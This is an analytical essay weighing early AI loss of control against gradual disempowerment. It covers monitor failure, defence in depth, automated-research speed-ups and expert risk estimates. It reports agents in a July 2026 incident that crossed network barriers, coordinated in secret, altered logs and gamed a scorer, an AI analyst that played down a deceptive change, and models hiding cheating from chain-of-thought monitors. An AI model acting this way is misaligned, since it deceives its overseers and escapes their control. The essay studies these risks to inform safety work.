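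The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out roughly 5 percent of the activity under investigation. One AI analyst described the software change without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to check, reported that the first might have made the incident sound too serious, since the other agents had approved the change. The investigators did not see either analyst straightforwardly lie, and they had no specific evidence that either played down the deception intentionally.

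The error was a mild but real example of Christiano's worry that AI monitors might share the faults of the systems they monitor. People caught it because they looked again at an incident they already knew was important. An employee responsible for alerts from thousands of agents would be less likely to catch such an error. A participant in the discussion of the report pointed out that this employee would mostly see AI-written summaries, and that any single transcript might not reveal that agents were coordinating.

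Models could also stop writing down the reasoning that overseers need to see. If developers penalise a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning, or chain of thought, it can learn to cheat without mentioning it. Many safety researchers therefore oppose any training on the chain of thought, but developers can do it by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of one such error. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, but argued that companies should routinely let outsiders judge whether their evidence supports their safety claims.

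Some training on reasoning may be safe. Another participant in the discussion suggested a separate phase that rewards a model only for reasoning clearly. The model would gain nothing by hiding a cheat in that phase, because finishing the task would earn no reward. The same person found the July transcripts less readable than earlier ones but still reasonably clear, and thought it too strong to claim that monitoring them would stop being sensible within a year. Future models might still do more of their reasoning internally, or drift into language that only other models understand. A chain of thought is useful to overseers only while models need to write one and have no strong reason to disguise it.

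### Safeguards that fail together

A developer without a perfect safeguard can combine several imperfect ones, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much protection this would give against misaligned AI. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but they would be no better than one if they always failed in the same cases.

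Even a modest overlap in the causes of safeguard failures can make safeguards much more likely to fail together. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would fail together in one case in a thousand. Suppose instead that half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared condition, which occurs 5 percent of the time and defeats all three. They would then fail together in at least one case in twenty, or fifty times as often, although each safeguard would look as reliable as before when considered alone.

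Dung, the philosopher who argued for disempowerment by 2100, and Mai compared seven ways of making AI safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models:

- People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they rate highly.
- An AI does the rating instead, following a written set of principles.
- A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor meant and does not copy its mistakes.

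These methods share nearly all their weaknesses. Each might fail if AI capabilities jumped suddenly or far exceeded the supervisor's, or if models learned early in training to pretend to have good values. Each also rests on the assumptions that judging work is much easier than doing it and that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. None reliably prevents emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Where one AI supervises another, the two might also collude.

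Other methods avoid many of these problems but have a high "safety tax", meaning that developers must give up a lot, often in performance, to make a system safe. One such proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. In another, iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept the safety tax because they would risk falling behind.

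An option that needs fewer resources might be to combine two methods with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, which could expose a system that was pretending to have good values. Representation engineering finds the internal patterns associated with behaviour such as dishonesty and alters them. It should be less vulnerable than debate to collusion and to large gains in capability. But both methods depend on good behaviour carrying over from training. Dung and Mai also knew of no highly capable general system that developers had trained through debate.

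Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests mostly on theoretical judgements about whether each weakness applies. Some of these judgements are uncertain even within the paper. For example, the summary table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai suggest in the text that it may be prone to both. Methods that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail together, since two methods could both be vulnerable to deceptive models but miss different ones. The analysis is better at showing that developers should not estimate risk by multiplying their safeguards' failure rates together than at showing how large the remaining risk is.

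It also leaves out monitoring and other protections that apply after training. Some of these, such as network barriers, work whether or not the model has good values, but skill at hacking threatens every protection that consists of software. In the July attack, agents crossed barriers, coordinated in secret and tried to change their logs, all within a week. A large improvement in hacking skill could therefore be the kind of shared condition that defeats several safeguards together.

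### Applying the lessons to more capable systems

An optimist can regard 2026 as useful practice, because misaligned behaviour appeared in systems that could not permanently escape correction, and developers learned from it. OpenAI found flaws it had not known about, repaired them and improved its monitors. Some optimists argue that if alignment has no general solution, it may be a long list of fairly easy tasks. The September tests fit that description quite well, since each discovery led to a particular repair, and AI did much of the searching. More capable models would be harder to contain, but they could also find more of the flaws first.

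Pessimists reply that developers repair only the failures they discover, a concern similar to Greenblatt's about concealed cheating. No one can tell from the 2026 incidents how many failures remain hidden, because those incidents include only the ones overseers found.

The July agents were also an easier case than the one pessimists fear. They mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer, and they discussed their plans at length in text that people could later read. The investigators' success in reconstructing those plans is good evidence about systems that pay little attention to human observers, but much weaker evidence about a system that understands that people will read its reasoning and has a strong reason to mislead them.

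More capable systems would also require more reliable oversight. Suppose monitors catch 99 percent of serious attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A company can apologise and improve its monitors if a missed attempt ends in stolen data, but catching the others doesn't help if one leaves a system permanently beyond correction. Besides improving monitors, developers could reduce the number of attempts through better training, or make sure that no single missed attempt is enough for a takeover.

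So far, people have recovered partly because the agents had narrow aims and still needed their developer's computers. A system that could run itself elsewhere or shape its successors might not have those limits. A two-month delay, like the one between the first message boards and the July attack, would then be far more dangerous.

This doesn't show that such a system would escape. It might face monitors designed with all of these incidents in mind, and its training might have made it less inclined to cheat. But the commenter's claim that near-term oversight might be technically easy needs qualifying. Developers have shown that they can find and repair failures in systems too limited to make those failures permanent, but not yet that they would notice failures in time in a system that could.

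### The cost of stopping

Events since 2024 have only partly matched Kokotajlo's description of company leaders. Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development. OpenAI's September halt was its second in three months, and the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. A company determined to reach an intelligence explosion whatever the risks would not have stopped training its best models.

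But the September halt lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Much of the work it did during the halt also served its commercial interests, since thieves can exploit flaws that let agents escape. The halt is good evidence that OpenAI will make a small sacrifice for safety after an embarrassing incident. It is much weaker evidence that any company would give up a large part of a model's performance, or stop for a year while its rivals continued.

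Participants in the 2024 exchange disagreed about how long a useful pause would have to be. One thought that even one year would substantially improve humanity's chances of staying in control. Another believed that a pause could delay dangerous AI but not prevent it, because better methods and cheaper hardware would eventually put such a system within reach of small data centres and then home computers. Governments would then have to monitor or confiscate ever smaller machines. This participant preferred a cautious government project that kept its AI under strict control. The objection is a serious one to a permanent ban that relies on controlling computers, but it is weaker against a one-year halt, which would not have to outlast ten years of technical progress.

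In his post, Critch says governments would most reduce the early risk by allowing a wide range of uses of AI but strictly prohibiting uncontrolled intelligence explosions, in which AI research and development is fully automated. Such a rule would target the dangerous step and leave most of the industry alone. It would also be expensive for the companies that expected to gain most from that step, and some government would have to enforce it against them.

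The United States government has shown little wish to slow AI development. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". His reason was that it was leading China by a lot and should stay ahead. The shared information could help each country recognise a danger, but neither would have to stop anything in response.

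The commenter in 2024 expected fear to change this. *AI 2027*, the forecast Kokotajlo helped write, implies that fear might not change it in time, and the July attack moved at least one person towards that view. That person, who works for an AI safety organisation and used to find the more extreme fears silly, wrote *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had relied on politicians and the public to crack down once the danger became obvious.

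After the attack, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default unless society responded strongly, but still thought it more likely than not that society would. The writer had earlier been confident because they assumed society would have five to ten years to react, enough for people to mobilise and governments to pass laws, but they now took seriously the possibility that it would have only six months to two years.

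## How fast AI will advance, and in how many hands

Slow decline requires years in which several firms and states compete and none can dominate the others. Whether that happens depends on how fast AI improves and how many developers stay near the front. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the first company or country to automate that research could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. If the speedup is small, rivals stay close, and competition has time to cause the decline that Critch and Kulveit describe.

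### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose one company automates AI research four months before its nearest rival, and its research then runs at ten times today's pace. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader will have made 40 months of progress at today's pace, instead of the four it would have made without the speed-up.

A forty-month lag would put the rival about as far behind as the AI of spring 2023 was behind the AI of September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. In 2023, AI could manage only tasks that take seconds.

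If the rival then speeds up just as much, it still trails by four months, but those months now contain ten times as much progress. It can close the gap only if the leader slows down.

The speed-up would probably be gradual. If the pace rose smoothly from today's level to ten times as fast over 18 months, a four-month lead would equal about five months of progress at today's pace early on and about 31 months by the end. Rivals and governments might see the gap widening and have some time to respond.

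Better AI also doesn't automatically bring more power. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberattack, but they also point out that even superhuman AI would have to wait for scientific experiments, supply chains and regulators. A company three years ahead in software could break into its rival's computers long before it could build an army. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends partly on how much the leader can do through computers alone.

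### Greenblatt's estimate of the speed-up

The tenfold pace is only an illustration, and Greenblatt has tried to estimate the real figure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025, he estimated that AI researchers would work about 60 times as fast as people. He started from a guess of about five times, then multiplied by three because they could work around the clock, by two for better coordination, and by two again because they could switch between more and less capable models as the work required.

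Research as a whole would speed up less, because all these researchers would share a limited number of chips for experiments. Greenblatt's median guess was that progress would run at about 20 times its current pace when full automation began. He expected that pace to slow within a year as the easiest discoveries ran out. Most of the year's progress might come in the first six months.

He expected effective computing power, which reflects both more computing and better algorithms, to grow by five or six orders of magnitude over the whole year. At the time of the interview, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were making it three to five times as effective each year. Together these gave a little over one order of magnitude a year, so six orders would be about five years of progress at that rate.

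Greenblatt is very uncertain. He has put a one in four chance on two years of progress or less in that first year, and the same chance on 12 orders of magnitude or more. He estimated that people had spent perhaps eight person-years modeling this question, and said that "no one knows" the answer.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, supports the prediction of a large speed-up by imagining the opposite change. It describes a lab with as much computing power as today's but fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this lab to make far less progress should expect a lab with a huge, fast automated workforce to make far more. This is a good argument against assuming that researchers hardly matter. But even if losing most of its researchers would slow a lab badly, adding many more might help very little, because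 they would have to share the same computing power.

If most of the progress comes in the first six months, the leader's advantage would peak and then shrink. The leader might be two years ahead when its rival automates research, but only slightly ahead a year later, unless it has used its advantage to stop the rival. A short burst of progress is therefore most dangerous if the leader, or a misaligned AI inside it, acts quickly.

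### Whether the feedback would sustain itself

Automation would speed up research even without a runaway process, and Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much. The pace after that first jump depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find.

Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, to measure the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays at a constant pace if *r* equals 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* for three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months.

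Computing power and training time could both limit how fast AI advances. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need more computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a company with a four-month lead would have time for only one such run. It would have to gain most of its advantage by improving a model it had already trained, or by making training much quicker.

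Chan and colleagues are describing a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of it. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much better AI increases research effort
- how much better algorithms improve AI

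Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. They put the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

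The feedback so far appears to be weaker than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if they are right and Claude was no help in early 2025, their productivity has grown by only about 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Growth of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

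But the result depends heavily on the first quantity. If it were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the estimated 9 percent would exceed it. At 1.2, the threshold would be about 13 percent. The 9 percent is probably too high, since it relies on engineers' self-assessments and engineering is only part of research. Still, the conclusion can change within the published range of one input, so the calculation is weak evidence that an explosion is far away. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

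Acceleration could also be real but limited. If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI cuts what one of them needs to almost nothing, the company's overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. AI might also get much better at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code, but improve less at strategy or biology. A leader could then be years ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in the abilities that would let it dominate others.

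A slower explosion would involve the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a second loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. This loop would need customers, investors and factories as well as a laboratory. Many firms and states could compete at increasing speed for several years, which is closer to Critch's production web than to a takeover that begins inside one company.

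### The evidence from 2026

Most of the data on automated research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

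Outsiders cannot check these figures, which mainly measure how much the companies use AI. A company can use far more AI without making discoveries much faster. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to cut the time research takes by 90 percent. The pace of research could therefore depend more on the last tasks people still do than on the first quarter of the work that AI takes over.

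Direct estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's engineers put the figure at four times. Anthropic also counted eight times as many merged lines of code per engineer per day as in 2024, but some of that code may be worth little. A 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers slower, which is a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much it helps them.

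There is also some evidence about the harder parts of research. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. A model from April 2026 made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Both results come from the developers, though OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate its model's failures.

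Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Notably, Pachocki and Clark want governments to prepare to constrain what their own companies are trying to do. They may know things outsiders don't, but they also work for companies that attract investment partly by seeming close to automating research, so their agreement cannot replace data that others can examine.

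Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project whose title places the intelligence explosion in 2027. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. Those answers came before the rapid automation of 2026. Clark's forecast could also be right even if AI progress accelerates only modestly, because a system that could build its successor might still have to wait for chips.

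### What could keep rivals close

The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) identified this premise in *Why They Disagree*, which uses language models to map the arguments in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

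LeCun's premise fits a world where researchers publish papers and change jobs, but it depends on ideas spreading faster than the leader finds new ones. Suppose a new method takes six months to reach rivals. If research sped up tenfold, the same six-month delay would leave them behind by five years of progress at today's pace.

Theft could close the gap much faster. A rival that stole the leader's best model would have the automated researcher itself, rather than a description of how to build one, but would still need chips to run it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers on the computing power it already has. A rival with a tenth of that computing power could run a tenth as many. The stolen model would also go out of date quickly. If research ran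 at ten times today's pace, a two-month-old copy would miss as much progress as researchers now make in 20 months.

Openly releasing models would give everyone with enough hardware the same capabilities. Companies are more likely to do this while they profit from it than after the models become their main source of new discoveries. Developers use new systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues note, and may automate much of their research before outsiders know. Several developers could therefore look close together in comparisons of public models while one of them was pulling ahead in private.

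Limits on computing power could keep some rivals close to the leader and exclude others. If progress depends mainly on how many experiments developers can run, a leader gains little from a million additional AI researchers who must wait for chips. A rival with as many chips could stay close, but a small developer with clever ideas and little hardware could not. This would probably leave a handful of well-supplied companies and states, enough for multipolar competition but far fewer than in LeCun's picture. The limit would also loosen over time, since the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months.

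A few close rivals would not guarantee a slow decline either. If they all accelerated together, firms and ministries might hand over decisions to AI in three years instead of thirty.

### Sudden catastrophe with obedient AI in many hands

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a sudden catastrophe with many actors, all of whose AI systems obey them.

In this scenario, developers solve alignment well enough to build AGI that follows orders. Progress is too slow at first for the leading group to safely carry out a pivotal act, a drastic step that stops anyone else from building AGI. The group might try to sabotage rival projects by hacking them, but that could fail or start a nuclear war. AGI therefore spreads to more and more governments, companies and people, and each copy can soon improve itself.

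Eventually, one holder orders its AGI to hide, build its own factories, perhaps underground, and make itself more intelligent until it can defeat everyone else. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins, so even a peaceful holder has reason to fear waiting. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship under whoever was ruthless enough to attack first.

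The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many actors hold such systems. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 5 percent with five holders and about 63 percent with a hundred. The writer thinks humanity could survive, though not indefinitely, with a handful of these systems under a few governments.

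The scenario's most doubtful step is that the first attacker wins. A hidden AGI can use only the energy and machinery it can conceal, while its rivals can openly improve their own AGIs with nearly all the world's chips. Secrecy helps an attacker only if a small hidden effort can outgrow a large visible one, or if attacking is so much easier than defending that the smaller side can still win. A footnote to the post cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre, who thinks the danger depends on weapons that can be developed cheaply or quietly and that favour the attacker or the more intelligent side.

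Some weapons fit this description better than others. Chan and colleagues expect that in computer security, attack and defence could both move at AI speed. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to each recipient. The scenario is therefore more convincing for an attacker willing to kill huge numbers of people than for one that wants to take over an intact economy.

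After discussing the post with readers, the writer came to expect that the first groups with AGI would see this danger and probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at considerable risk. The writer hoped they would declare a worldwide halt to further AGI development, share the benefits and use their AGI to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. That would prevent the war but also end the multipolar world and give a small group enormous power. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the halt took effect. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke pre-emptive action.

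This catastrophe would be neither early loss of control, because the AI obeys orders throughout, nor multipolar decline, because people do not gradually hand over their decisions. It most resembles the scenario in the argument against Critch, in which somebody uses faster technology to destroy humanity before a slow decline could. Better alignment would not prevent it. Wider access to AGI might protect people from a dictator, but it could also make this catastrophe more likely.

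### Observations that would favour each pathway

The share of code that AI writes could approach 100 percent on either pathway, so it is weak evidence of which is more likely. Better evidence would be algorithms improving much faster than their recent rate of roughly threefold a year without a matching increase in staff or chips. That would suggest strong feedback and make an early loss of control more likely, especially if developers still struggled to oversee their systems. If AI did most of the research and the pace hardly changed, bottlenecks would be the better explanation, and a long period of competition would become more likely.

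Companies could test for those bottlenecks fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little by itself, a vast automated workforce would probably speed up progress less than hoped. Randomly varying how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets would be a more reliable test, but an expensive one.

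How developers use their chips would also be informative. Greenblatt thinks a company with fully automated research might devote 80 percent of its computing power to internal work, leaving customers with higher prices and less access. A leading company that began turning away profitable business to run more research would probably believe it could gain a decisive lead. Falling prices and quick public releases would fit a world where developers compete mainly for customers and firms throughout the economy automate because their competitors have.

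The gap between developers is best measured in capabilities as well as months. A rival that always matches the leader four months later keeps pace if progress is steady but falls further behind in capabilities if progress is accelerating. The comparison would have to include unreleased models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

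Evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more would be most useful for judging the risk of a sudden multipolar catastrophe. If AI helps defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, and governments can detect hidden data centres and factories, several holders of powerful AI might coexist for years. But if small groups can prepare devastating attacks undetected, widespread access to AI could cause a sudden existential catastrophe even if the AI is obedient.

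## Comparing the two risks and deciding where effort should go

Critch has given the clearest pair of numbers. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems, in a way that leads to extinction, at about 35 percent. He gave a further 50 percent chance that people survive that period but then gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, which leaves 15 percent for survival. Of the early risk, 28 percentage points are for extinction becoming inevitable before 2030, and 40 points of the slow risk are for it becoming inevitable between 2030 and 2040. Critch argues for both pathways but shows no calculation behind either number.

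### Other estimates

A participant in an online discussion of Kulveit and co-authors' 2025 paper also thought the slow risk was larger. They put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at about 40 percent, and the chance of AI scheming and taking over directly at 20 percent, or 10 percent once developers had applied safeguards. The estimate has no deadline, and the 40 percent combines outcomes that Davidson would keep separate, so someone could accept it and still believe that nearly all of that risk is of a few people ending up in charge.

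In 2023, Christiano gave a more detailed breakdown of his own estimate. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete at 46 percent. AI takeover accounted for 22 percentage points, with 15 for takeover by systems that people build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. Another 9 points were for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 were for humanity ruining its future by other means, such as driving itself crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

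Christiano's categories don't match the two pathways, so the ranking depends on how one sorts them. If all takeovers count as early loss of control and only the last category counts as slow decline, the early risk is larger, at 22 percent against 15. If the later takeovers count as slow decline, then slow decline is larger, also at 22 percent against 15. Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely, because he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent on another. Another researcher replied with a similar figure for takeover, 24 percent, but suspected that the agreement mostly showed how little information such numbers carry. This researcher assigned a third of the probability to outcomes that fitted none of their categories.

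Surveys have not settled the ranking either. In August 2020, three researchers sent questions to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The five named scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence that quickly dominates the world, the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent.

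Estimates varied widely around those medians. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more. The typical respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. More than two-thirds had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates both ChatGPT and the version of slow decline described by Kulveit and co-authors.

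Newer surveys cover different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. If progress is slow, the figure is 2 percent. The question does not distinguish a takeover from a war or an engineered disease, and it leaves out permanent disempowerment and any extinction so slow that fewer than a tenth of people die in each five-year period.

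*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sorts risks by their source. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continued. That estimate includes harm from malicious people, malfunctions and misaligned AI. The experts rated competition between developers and the centralisation of power separately, so a single disaster could belong under all three headings.

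In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The organisers requested a single estimate covering both outcomes and did not ask how either would come about. Some respondents added that disempowerment might not be a catastrophe if human values still shaped the future.

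### Why the numbers cannot simply be lined up

Critch's 50 percent refers to extinction, the discussion participant's 40 percent includes the loss of democracy, and Christiano's 46 percent includes dystopias in which nobody dies. Someone could therefore give slow decline a higher probability than Critch does and still be more hopeful about human survival.

The estimates also include guesses about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano put the chance that human-built AI would take over at 15 percent, but thought it would be more like 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it. His lower estimate is partly a forecast that safety work will succeed, so it isn't a reason to stop that work. The participant's drop from 20 to 10 percent has the same explanation.

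A less likely disaster can contribute as much existential risk as a more likely one if humanity is less likely to recover from it. A 2023 entry to an essay competition on AI risk illustrates this with estimates that assume developers build AGI by 2070. It put the probability of a catastrophe that involves losing control of AI at 9.1 percent, and of one that does not at 16.9 percent. But it estimated that humanity would fail to recover from 63 percent of the first kind and only 36 percent of the second, so the existential risks were nearly equal, at 5.7 and 6.0 percent. The inputs were mostly the writers' own guesses, and the second figure is not an estimate of slow decline because it includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

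### Removing one risk at a time

Even rough estimates can show how much reducing each risk would help. Critch's 50 percent risk of slow decline is a share of all futures, but only 65 percent of futures survive the early period. Among those, the risk is 50 ÷ 65, or about 77 percent.

On Critch's numbers, eliminating the early risk alone would lower the total risk only from 85 to 77 percent, because every future would then reach the second stage, where 77 percent would be lost. Eliminating the slow risk alone would lower the total to 35 percent.

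The result reverses if the early risk is 30 percent and the slow risk is 3 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the gap between them is about the tenfold gap that Davidson guessed.

| | Critch's numbers | Illustrative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | 35% | 30% |
| Slow decline, as a share of all futures | 50% | 3% |
| Slow decline, among futures that survive the early period | 77% | 4.3% |
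| Total risk | 85% | 33% |
| Total if the early risk disappears | 77% | 4.3% |
| Total if the slow risk disappears | 35% | 30% |

The table follows a general rule. If *e* is again the early risk and *d* the slow risk among surviving futures, removing the early risk lowers the total risk by *e* × (1 − *d*), and removing the slow risk lowers it by (1 − *e*) × *d*. The first reduction is larger exactly when *e* is larger than *d*.

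Removing the smaller risk can therefore reduce the total risk more than removing the larger one. If *e* is 40 percent and *d* is 50 percent, early loss of control ends 40 percent of all futures, and slow decline ends half of the remaining 60 percent, or 30 percent of all futures. Removing the early risk would lower the total from 70 to 50 percent, while removing the slow risk would lower it to 40 percent. Removing the early risk helps less because slow decline would still end half of the futures that early loss of control would have ended.

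In practice nobody can remove either risk completely. On Critch's numbers, halving the early risk would lower the total from 85 to 81 percent, halving *d* would lower it to 60 percent, and halving both would lower it to 49 percent. The combined reduction of 36 points is larger than the sum of the two separate reductions, which is 29 points. Work on either risk becomes more valuable as the other shrinks, because avoiding existential catastrophe requires avoiding both.

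### When surviving the first risk changes the second

These calculations assume that a future in which we avert early loss of control faces the same risk of slow decline as any other surviving future. Its actual risk could be higher or lower.

Preventing an early takeover might make slow decline less likely. If governments did so by learning to inspect AI companies and agreeing to limit automated research, the inspectors and agreements would still exist ten years later, when the danger was the automation of banks and armies. A frightening incident might also leave voters more cautious about handing decisions to AI. If the slow risk were only 40 percent in futures where an early takeover had been prevented, removing the early risk on Critch's numbers would lower the total from 85 to 64 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 8.

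But the futures saved from early loss of control might also be unusually dangerous. Early loss of control is most likely where developers race, governments are weak and nobody slows down. If a technical breakthrough in alignment prevents it, the race continues, and people have more reason to trust the machines they hand their work to. If the risk of slow decline in those futures were 90 percent, the total risk would still be about 82 percent after the early risk was removed.

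The two risks can also worsen each other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI can leave institutions less able to protect against a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. For example, a government that has replaced most of its technical staff with AI might be unable to tell whether a new model is safe to release. If a failed takeover then damaged the power grid, the government might put AI in charge of the emergency and never take back control.

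It is hard to say which of these effects is strongest. The 21-point and 3-point gains both start from Critch's numbers, so anyone who uses those numbers to choose between the risks needs a view on both how large the early danger is and how it would be avoided.

### Tractability, neglect and urgency

The size of a risk matters less to a donor or researcher than how much they can reduce it. Suppose ten researchers could cut a 10 percent early risk by a twentieth, or a 30 percent slow risk by a hundredth. Ignoring overlap between the risks, they would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points in the first case and 0.3 in the second. They should therefore work on the early risk, even though it is a third of the size.

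Research on early loss of control is probably more tractable than research on slow decline. A developer can test whether a monitor catches misbehaving agents and fix it if it fails, as OpenAI did in 2026. Nobody can similarly test whether a democracy would survive the automation of its economy. Kulveit and co-authors say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. In its profile of the problem, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is unsure which interventions are best and mainly recommends more research. It adds that there may be no good solutions.

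Critch argues for working on the slow risk largely because he thinks it is neglected. He began working on loss of control when few others did, and by 2024 he thought his community no longer neglected it. He had concluded around 2016 that risks from many AI systems would receive less attention, because researchers find them harder to turn into well-defined problems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and co-authors likewise wrote that misuse and sudden takeover had motivated most work on existential risk from AI.

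Neglect is a good reason to expect that some easy, useful work remains. But if people neglect a problem because they cannot find anything useful to do, another researcher may not find anything either. Critch's explanation of the neglect partly supports this reading. The slow risk has also drawn more attention since he wrote, though 80,000 Hours names only four organisations where people might work on it.

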